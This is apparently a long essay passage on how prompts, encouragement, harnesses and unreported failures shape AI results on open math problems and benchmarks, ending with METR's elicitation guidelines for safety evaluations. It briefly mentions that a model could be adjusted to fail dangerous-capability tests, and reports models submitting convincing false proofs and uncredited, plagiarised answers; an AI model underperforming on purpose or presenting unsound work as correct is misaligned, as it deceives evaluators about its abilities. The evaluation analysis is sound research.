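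Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that Alpöge did not simply type "Solve Riemann". Anthropic's summer experiment came close to testing that prompt. A non-mathematician asked for a proof, added encouragement and got a better bound, while an expert later got the full theorem. This fits Marcus's view, but the later work could also draw on new results from October, and it probably involved more effort and perhaps a stronger model. Alpöge's success shows that he and Claude could prove the theorem together, but not whether Claude could have done it alone. An unguided run with the November model and the same budget would be a fairer comparison.

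### Short prompts that also worked

Long instructions and repeated encouragement are not always necessary. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced mathematical training, solved a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős with one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős defined a score for such sets and guessed that, as the numbers in them grow larger, the highest possible score falls to exactly one.

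Price did not know the history of the problem. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he was entering Erdős problems into ChatGPT on an idle Monday to see what answers it would give. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, recognised that the answer might be important and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had worked on the same question, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it. Price therefore obtained the proof without expertise but relied on other people's expertise to understand it.

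OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, announced in May 2026, also started with a plain request. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős, who posed it, guessed in 1946 that a carefully spaced grid gives about the most pairs possible. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company gave the problem to an internal model and asked whether Erdős was right. The model found an arrangement with more pairs than the grid.

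This case shows the danger of telling a model to assume that a proof exists, which here would have pointed it away from the solution. Most experts had believed Erdős and spent their time trying to prove him right. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks the experts who checked the answer would have found it themselves if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample.

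On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A single prompt can still be long, as the cycle double cover prompt was. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This modest use of agents and computing suggests that stronger models can solve many open problems without teams of agents or days of encouragement.

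At least one major result in the release did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer part of the region where they could lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, infer from OpenAI's note that the result used far more than three hours of computing.

### Why successful prompts are weak evidence

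The AES project comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The same model was giving reasons to stop, then received one message and began searching for new ideas. The message probably changed what the model did. But it worked by leading the model to rewrite its harness, and the run also continued for days at great expense, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the wording. In the zeta project, the second attempt had more encouragement than the first, but it also had more computing and 650 failed ideas to learn from, so it might have succeeded after a plain "try again".

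Even a phrase that appears in every published success may have no effect. Let $S$ be success and $E$ the presence of encouragement in a run. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid \text{no } E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(\text{no } E \mid S)} \bigg/ \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{no } E)}.$$

Published successes can show how common encouragement was among successful runs, but estimating how much more likely a run is to succeed with encouragement also requires a record of the failures. For example, if nine out of ten successful runs contained encouragement and half of all runs did, encouraged runs were nine times as likely to succeed as the others. If nine out of ten of all runs contained it, encouraged runs were no more likely to succeed. Encouragement may well be routine in such projects. Anthropic also describes people offering occasional encouragement during its formalisation in Lean of the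 existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A proper test would give one model the same problem many times and remove one part of the prompt at a time. One of the few similar published comparisons ran the same underlying model in two harnesses, Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think. Repeating runs on the scale of the AES project would cost millions of dollars. A newer model may also have learned the published proof in training, so the test has to use the original model without web access.

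### The missing failures

OpenAI announced ten other results at the beginning of August 2026, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison asked how many other problems the company had paid for without getting a solution, and wrote that he wanted to see the prompts. His *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) gives the cost as under $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's own wording, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives a total of about $2,000 for all ten.

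Senén Barro, who directs a research centre for intelligent technologies at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the announcement to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not of the others. He told Science Media Centre Spain, in *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, that the unreported failures do not make the proofs less valuable. They do affect how much the proofs cost and what anyone can learn from the method.

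If each attempt costs $c$ and a share $q$ of attempts succeed, the cost per success is $c/q$. An account on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%. If that is true and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per solution, counting failed attempts, was $10,000 instead of $200. Failed attempts may well cost more, because a run can stop once it finds a proof.

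The October release partly answers Willison's question, because OpenAI published statistics on its attempts. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that the company had tried, or 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate of complete solutions is about 6%. An earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but such rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. At the 9% rate, including failed attempts raises the time per published result from three hours to about 32, if the failures took equally long.

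These rates are remarkable for open problems, but the same standard procedure still usually failed, so the successes differed from the failures mostly in the problem or in luck. Only ten of the October results come with their prompts, and there is no matching set of prompts from failed attempts for comparison.

Outsiders occasionally publish their failed attempts. After the unit distance result, the computer scientist Pradipta Mitra tried GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, on two open problems from old papers on wireless networks. In *LLMs and Napkin Problems* (Mitra, 2026), he describes OpenAI's prompt as hardly more complicated than a request to solve the problem. He had GPT rewrite his prompt to match OpenAI's in style and content, but the model still failed.

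Mitra found it hard to believe that his problems were as deep as Erdős's. He preferred ChatGPT's explanation that mathematicians have written far more about the area around the unit distance problem, so a model is more likely to come across the right chain of ideas. The Bayesian account of prompting predicts something similar, because a method common in the training text has a higher prior. But OpenAI had used a different, internal model, and two problems are too few to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the amount of writing. Mitra's failure does show that copying a successful prompt doesn't guarantee success on other problems.

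### First Proof

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI systems under better conditions. In February 2026 they released ten problems that had come up in their colleagues' research and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. People had already written proofs but had not published them, so a system could not find the answers online.

According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems between them, but the organisers could not always tell how much of the work the systems had done themselves. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's models had worked with "expert feedback" from human mathematicians. The Stack reported that the company's researchers had prompted the models by hand and kept no clear transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix with examples meant to simulate those exchanges,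 but simulated examples cannot show whether the original questions contained hints.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves for up to 24 hours per problem. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses. Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them. A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University did best, at a computing cost of $3,186. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved several problems for $117, while the most expensive harness cost nearly $4,800. Higher spending did not reliably produce better answers, although the harnesses also differed in how they used the models.

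The organisers told every system in the round to include full citations, but some correct answers followed published work so closely, without credit, that the referees would have rejected them for plagiarism.

These rules make the results much easier to interpret than a company's announcement. They also exclude the kind of guidance Alpöge gave, so First Proof measures what a system can do without further help once someone has posed the problem. Measuring what an expert's guidance adds would require a separate test with complete transcripts.

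### Controlled tests of encouragement and giving up

Claude needed to be told not to give up on the zeta problem. Anthropic suggests that its initial doubts came from training, which included a great deal about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. Most attempts on the Riemann hypothesis in the training text ended in failure, so a model pretrained on that text would predict that the next attempt would fail too. The prediction was also out of date, since most of the text about AI described weaker models.

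In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested encouragement by putting a short prefix before ordinary tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. They compared ten prefixes with no prefix. One promised a $1,000 reward for success, some invoked guilt or punishment, and another warned that the task was probably too difficult and that effort would make no real difference. They used five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

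The discouraging prefixes reliably led to shorter answers with lower scores for effort and performance. The encouraging ones improved results for some combinations of model and prefix but not for others. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided one described as futile and tended to pick one that came with a reward or a threat. So a tip or a threat could change which task a model chose without reliably improving how well it did the task. Another language model graded the answers and may have marked short ones down partly for being short.

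The asymmetry suggests that encouragement helps mainly by counteracting discouragement. A promised reward adds little when a model is already trying to write a summary. In the AES runs, however, the model had already described the task as hopeless in its own messages, which resembled the discouraging prefix. A long project also has many more points at which a model can stop than a single summary does. No published experiment has tested encouragement on long research tasks with current models.

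Training can also make a model give up on questions it could answer. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The person reacting believed they were incapable in one version and capable in another. The training contained no factual questions. Afterwards, the "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to questions that they had previously answered correctly.

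This shows that a model can fail to use knowledge it has, for reasons unrelated to the question. A test that counted "I don't know" as wrong would underestimate such a model's ability. However, the comparison is with models trained to express confidence, so part of the ratio may come from those models abstaining less than usual. Wu and colleagues also described the belief in the prompt instead of training it in. On a questionnaire about everyday situations, the description had almost no effect beyond favouring replies that resembled its wording, so there is reason to doubt that one encouraging sentence can always undo the effects of training.

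Giving up is sometimes the right response, because a model told to return only with a complete proof may return a false one when the problem has no solution. Scientific American reported that most of the proofs submitted in First Proof's February round appeared to be convincing nonsense. OpenAI's chief scientist initially thought that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, but the company later withdrew that judgement about one of them. The cycle double cover prompt pushes the model hard for a positive answer, so its use of agents to look for flaws in each proof is a sensible precaution.

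It is reasonable to push a model harder when its results are easier to check. A Lean proof either passes or fails, and a counterexample is often quick to verify, so thousands of false attempts do little harm. The AES method had no such check. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### Known methods or new ideas

Mathematicians disagree about how new these results are. One view is that the models combined existing methods with unusual persistence, which is how Scientific American describes the cycle double cover proof. Noga Alon of Princeton was surprised at how short that proof was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the unit distance result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Wood found very similar ideas in earlier papers that the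 model had not credited.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought the model was lucky in the unit distance case to find a problem where experts had missed an approach within their reach, but guessed that such problems "are actually not that rare". Sutherland's explanation is that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for decades. If so, some famous open problems were easier than they seemed, and solving them is better evidence of a model's persistence than of its originality.

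Others see new ideas in the results. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem of the zeta zeros needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide", in a comment that TechSpot reprints. Sutherland, despite his view of the easier problems, called the zeta result further evidence that AI can do interesting research and not only solve specific problems people give it. Tao said of Price's problem that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers", but added that its long-term importance was uncertain.

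Maynard's and Bubeck's views are closer than they sound. The zeta proof combines recent papers by several mathematicians with work that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000, and Price's answer uses a formula that was well known in related areas. Both results put existing work together in a new way. Maynard can call the decision to do so an idea even if, as Bubeck says of similar work, nothing fundamental is new.

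A stricter standard is whether a model can invent concepts or questions that other people then work on. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's editors, said in June that AI had shown aptitude only for solving problems, not for asking questions or developing frameworks. His colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over several months, and one was really good. The Riemann proof may contain a new framework, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell.

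In judging the effect of prompting, the source of the decisive idea matters more than its novelty. Sumner's messages contained no mathematics, so the idea behind the 67.2% bound cannot have come from them. The model assembled it from its training, the papers it read and its own failed attempts. Alpöge's prompts contained a strategy that only a few people could have supplied. Both results went beyond anything in the training text, but only the zeta bound shows that a model can produce such a result without mathematical help from the user.

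## Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Two studies meant to measure the same ability rarely do so under the same conditions. They may use different prompts, and one team may have tried many more prompts than the other before choosing one. Studies that report the gain from a technique may measure it against different baselines. The harness, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule can also differ.

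Let $c$ stand for all of these conditions together and $S(m, c)$ for the score of model $m$ under them. If one study tests model $m_1$ under conditions $c_1$ and another tests $m_2$ under $c_2$, the gap between their scores has two parts:

$$S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_2, c_2) = \underbrace{S(m_1, c_1) - S(m_2, c_1)}_{\text{models}} + \underbrace{S(m_2, c_1) - S(m_2, c_2)}_{\text{conditions}}.$$

Anyone comparing the models wants only the part labelled "models". Calculating it requires a test of $m_2$ under $c_1$, which neither study ran.

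A score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had and how the study counted them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. A study that allows five attempts and counts any success will record a success 83% of the time, while one that requires all five attempts to succeed will record one 0.2% of the time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives separate results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing.

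### Trying more prompts

Unequal effort in searching for a prompt has a predictable effect. Let a prompt's true score be the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the true scores of equally sensible prompts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $k$ prompts has an expected score of

$$\mu + \sigma e_k, \qquad e_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz,$$

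where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of it below $z$. The table uses a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Prompts tried | Best true score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 |

Two teams with equally good models would therefore report scores about 3 points apart if one tried 10 prompts and the other tried 100. A team that used the first sensible prompt it wrote would score, on average, 7.5 points below the team that tried 100. The higher scores are real because the winning prompts do work better, but the gap between the teams comes from how many prompts each one tried.

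The table assumes that the prompts are independent draws and that their scores follow a bell curve. A hundred near-copies of one prompt would yield much less, and the bell curve must be inaccurate near 100%, because scores cannot exceed that.

### Choosing the prompt on the test questions

A real team sees only each prompt's score on a limited set of questions, so part of the winner's lead is luck.

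Suppose ten prompts are tested on 200 questions, and their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The random choice of questions adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or 3.2 points. The measured scores would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3.2^2}$, or 4.4 points, and the best of the ten would typically score 6.8 points above average. About 3.1 of those points would reflect a better prompt, and the other 3.7 would disappear on new questions. In practice the share due to luck is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and some of the error affects every score equally.

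Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often a search for the best prompt picks the same winner. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and MMLU. For each of three small open models, they ranked the prompts on five random samples of each size (50, 100 and 200 questions).

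Even with 200 questions per sample, the five samples produced between three and five different top-scoring prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, every sample had a different one. The full ranking was often much more stable. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the rank correlation between samples averaged 0.91, where 1 means an identical order, yet three different prompts came first. A sample of 200 questions is enough to identify the bad prompts, but the good ones score too close together to be separated.

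Failing to find the best prompt lowers performance only slightly, as in Wenliang and colleagues' coin experiments. But a published comparison is biased if the team reports the winning prompt's score on the same questions it used to select that prompt.

Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious selection rule, which penalises prompts whose scores varied a lot between samples. Compared with choosing by the plain average, their results show three gains, two losses and four ties, so the rule is not a dependable fix, although they write that it consistently matched or beat the plain average on GSM8K. Retesting the winning prompt on new questions removes the bias directly, but leaves fewer questions for the search.

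### Requested and forced baselines

The gain from a technique depends as much on the baseline as on the technique. The baseline for chain of thought is a direct answer, but *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows that many "direct" answers are not direct. Of 20 published comparisons with such a baseline, only four constrained the answer, and the other 16 left the model free to write out its reasoning.

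Ariel and colleagues compared two baselines. In the requested-answer baseline, the prompt tells the model to give only its final answer. In the forced-answer baseline, the evaluator also writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, on competition mathematics from MATH-500 and on the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

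The models often failed to follow the instruction to give only the answer. On a question about dividing 10 by 2/3, one model first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. On each of the mathematics benchmarks, an average of 43% of the answers given under this instruction ran past 16 tokens, and on GSM8K the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. About two-thirds of these long answers contained a step of reasoning, while most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Even when the prompt forbade showing working "under any circumstances", a third of the GSM8K answers were long.

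This hidden reasoning raised the baseline. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with chain of thought.

Simple algebra shows how much of the gain disappears. Let $C$, $R$ and $F$ be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, with requested answers and with forced answers, and let $w$ be the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain of thought and short ones like forced answers, then $R = wC + (1-w)F$, and so

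$$C - R = (1-w)(C - F).$$

If a model writes long answers to 90% of questions, its gain from chain of thought will appear only a tenth as large against requested answers as against forced ones. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, the most accurate model in the study, wrote long answers to 79% of the questions in MATH-500. It gained 16.0 points from chain of thought against forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of $0.21 \times 16.0$, or 3.4 points, against requested ones. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

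Because models differ in how often they reason unasked, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most from chain of thought. Suppose that, measured against forced answers, chain of thought raises one model from 40% to 80% and another from 40% to 60%. If the first model reasons in 90% of its requested answers and the second never does, their gains against requested answers are 4 and 20 points, which reverses their order. Switching baselines reversed the order of 20% of all pairs of models on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard, while switching prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8%. Many of the reversals involved clear differences in gains. Of the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

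Whether examples helped also depended on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues showed the models five solved GSM8K questions with only the final answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points when the researchers requested answers, and rose by an average of 2.87 points when they forced them. The examples led the models to give bare answers too, which cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. With requested answers, this removed reasoning that had been helping, but forced answers had no reasoning to remove.

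The choice of baseline also affects claims about model size. On MATH-500, chain of thought helped larger models more in seven of eight model families when compared with requested answers, but in only four when compared with forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the count rose from six with requested answers to eight with forced ones.

Neither baseline perfectly isolates the effect of reasoning, since starting a model's reply for it can change the answer in other ways. One Qwen model hardly ever wrote out working when asked for an answer, yet scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, where long answers were often long names. The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for bare answers should measure gains against requested answers, because that is what its users will get. Measuring how much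 written reasoning adds requires the forced baseline, or at least a count of how many direct answers were long.

Ariel and colleagues class the direct prompt in *ReasonLab* as one that requests a direct answer but doesn't enforce it, so models may have written out some reasoning anyway. The gain of about 4 points that Preet and colleagues found for "think step by step" may therefore understate the effect of written reasoning, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how long the direct answers were. The problem is likely to grow, because the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

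### Prompts that change a ranking

Using different prompts for different models can change how the models rank, even when every prompt is reasonable. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested this on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that software can search or sort them. Many of these models take a short instruction with the text. Leaderboards usually test each model with a single instruction per task, and a model's developers may supply that instruction themselves.

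Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 instructions for each of 11 tasks and tested six embedding models with all of them. They ranked the models by Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each task. Each of the six models, including bge-small, which came last with the default instructions, came first when it had its best instructions and the other five had their worst.

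Prompt choice can distort comparisons more in a paper than on an ordinary leaderboard, because researchers often choose the prompts for both their own model and its rivals, while a developer on a leaderboard controls only its own. In a test by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best instructions and the other models kept the defaults. They also found that most models' published scores were above the median of the scores those models got with different instructions. This may be unintentional, since it can happen whenever developers publish the prompt that worked best during development.

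These models are small and do not write text, so the effect may be smaller or larger for chatbots. Some of the variation in scores is luck, because the best and worst instructions are simply those that scored highest and lowest on the test data.

### Harnesses and budgets

Changing the harness can affect scores much more than changing the prompt. The clearest current example is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, where a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

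In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected to the benchmark's official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company's official scores to keep comparisons fair.

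ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups and reported both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
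|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter only lets the model keep its own earlier thinking. It gives no hints about the games, so the higher score is good evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The Standard score also measures how well the model plays after losing its earlier thinking.

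The organisers' current rule is to report results from the two harnesses separately and label each one, but people still mix them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's own *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column.

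A harness that suits one model may also limit another's performance. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each of two models completed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
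| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude leads by 8 points in the OpenHands harness and trails by 30 in PI. Its lead in OpenHands amounts to five tasks, and Li and colleagues ran each task only once, so the lead could easily be chance. The 38-point swing between harnesses is hard to attribute to luck, so it is much stronger evidence that the harness changes the size of the gap.

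The run records suggest how small design choices produce such differences. The PI harness sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra was protected because it set its own limits on most of its commands. In another task, Kimi K3 left an image editor waiting indefinitely for input in both PI and openJiuwen. The PI run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline, but in openJiuwen the command timed out after five minutes, and the model found the cause and finished the task. Anyone who saw only the PI score would conclude that Kimi could not recover from the error, but in PI it never received any sign that an error had occurred.

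Other studies differ on how often harnesses change rankings. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversals. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in one harness and 0.698 in another, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than 0.01. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order on AI research tasks in all three harness settings, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. All the harnesses there were mature coding tools, which may explain why switching between them had so little effect. ARC Prize's Standard harness removes something the model relies on, so it has a much larger effect.

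### Reporting more than one score

If one wording gives an unreliable score, an obvious remedy is to use several and report how the results vary. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, do this for each question separately. They define a question's accessibility, $A_q$, as the chance that a model answers it correctly under a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. The distribution of $A_q$ over a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile. Two summaries of the profile describe what happens with $k$ different wordings:

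$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1 - (1 - A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right].$$

Access@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and Reliable@$k$ is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Suppose two models face the same ten questions. Model A always answers six correctly and never answers the other four correctly, while Model B has a 60% chance of answering each of the ten correctly.

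| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Reliable@5 | 60% | 8% |

Model B is the better choice if a program can check each answer and ask again, while Model A is better if nobody will notice a mistake. The average score does not show this difference.

Real models differ less. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with average accessibility within 2 points of each other, and in 53% of these pairs one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Much of this disagreement follows from how the measures are calculated. For $k = 2$, the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. But on MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, while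 Llama 3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

A profile can also show changes that accuracy does not. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the original MMLU wordings by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

Faghih and colleagues checked that wording, and not just random variation, causes these differences. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Romanou and colleagues could not separate the effect of wording from random variation in *Brittlebench*.

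Using ten wordings for every question takes ten times as many model calls as a normal run, but a rougher profile can take no more calls than a normal run. Faghih and colleagues used two wordings for a random half of the questions. This estimated the average, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points nearly every time on the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, but was less reliable on the two smaller benchmarks. A language model wrote the wordings, so they may not vary the way real users' questions do.

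It is hard to give every model the same budget, because equal limits on money, tokens or actions would favour different models and settings. GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness cost more at its low reasoning setting than at its maximum, and scored 45 points lower. Li and colleagues found that it cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it completed fewer tasks. A limit can also be too low for the most capable systems. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all of the Astra runs cost more.

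Publishing the prompts takes little effort and lets other researchers run the missing test described at the start of this section, with one study's model under the other study's conditions. But the winning prompt alone doesn't show how many others were tried, so researchers also need to report that number and which questions they used to choose the prompt. For long tasks, they need to publish the harness too, including details such as time limits. Li and colleagues released their code and all 6,204 scored runs. Companies may be less willing to do this when the harness is a product they sell.

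### The same prompt for every model or the best prompt for each

Even with complete disclosure, evaluators must decide whether to give all models the same prompt and harness. Doing so makes the test easy to repeat and prevents a team from putting more effort into its own model's setup. But the same setup may suit one model better than another, as the results for Claude and GPT-6 Astra show. The Decoder describes a similar dispute over whether ARC Prize's original harness used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

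Giving each model its own best prompt comes closer to measuring what the model can do. It takes more work, since every model needs a search, and avoiding the biases described above requires equal effort for each model and fresh questions. The benefit is more than luck. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment that chose harnesses on one set of tasks and tested them on another. In each of 20 repetitions, choosing a harness for each model produced more results that were fully correct than using a single harness for all of them.

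Testing models on one shared prompt can favour a different model from testing each on its own best prompt, without either method being wrong. Suppose model A averages 72% over sensible prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3. If a prompt's effect on one model is independent of its effect on the other, A will score higher in about 74% of comparisons that use one shared prompt. If each model gets the best of ten prompts, B will average 74.6% and A 73.5%. A is the safer choice for people who will write their own prompts, but using each model's best prompt is the fairer way to test which is more capable, provided that the searches were equally thorough.

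Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two designs for long tasks, either running every model in the same fixed harness or testing every model in every harness. They also argue that the choice of harness often affects scores more than the choice of model. On one set of programming tasks, six leading models differed by 4.9 points in a shared harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But the argument applies only to models of similar ability, whose scores are already close, and some of the evidence comes from companies that sell harnesses.

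Testing every model in every harness is the most informative design, because it shows how each model does both in a shared harness and in its best one. It is also the most expensive. At the prices of the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3, running each combination of five models and five harnesses just once would cost between about $430,000 and $1.2 million.

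## How evaluators look for a model's best performance

Safety evaluators often need to know whether a model could do something dangerous if someone tried hard enough to make it, which is a different question from how two models compare under equal conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws but could not complete an attack on a well-defended system by itself. OpenAI cites this in explaining why it rates the model below "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity risk. If a better prompt or harness would have made the attack succeed, that rating could be wrong. A benchmark score that records how often a model succeeds on one attempt under one prompt can't rule this out, so evaluators need an upper estimate of what the model can do.

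METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, explained why evaluators need to look for a model's best performance when it published example guidelines for elicitation in March 2024. Someone may steal a model, or download it if its weights are public, and then train it further. Even if the weights are secure, many users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest users will achieve. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has adjusted its model to fail the tasks in the test, which serious elicitation makes harder to do.

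### METR's 2024 guidelines

No evaluator can try everything that future users will try, so METR does a moderate amount of elicitation, looks at the remaining failures, and estimates which ones would be easy to fix with more work.

The guidelines divide failures into three kinds. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, and one fix removes it on almost every task. Examples are a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions and a model that refuses on ethical grounds. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" is easy to fix for one task, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, a model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but it may then make more mistakes on other tasks.

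The procedure is as follows:

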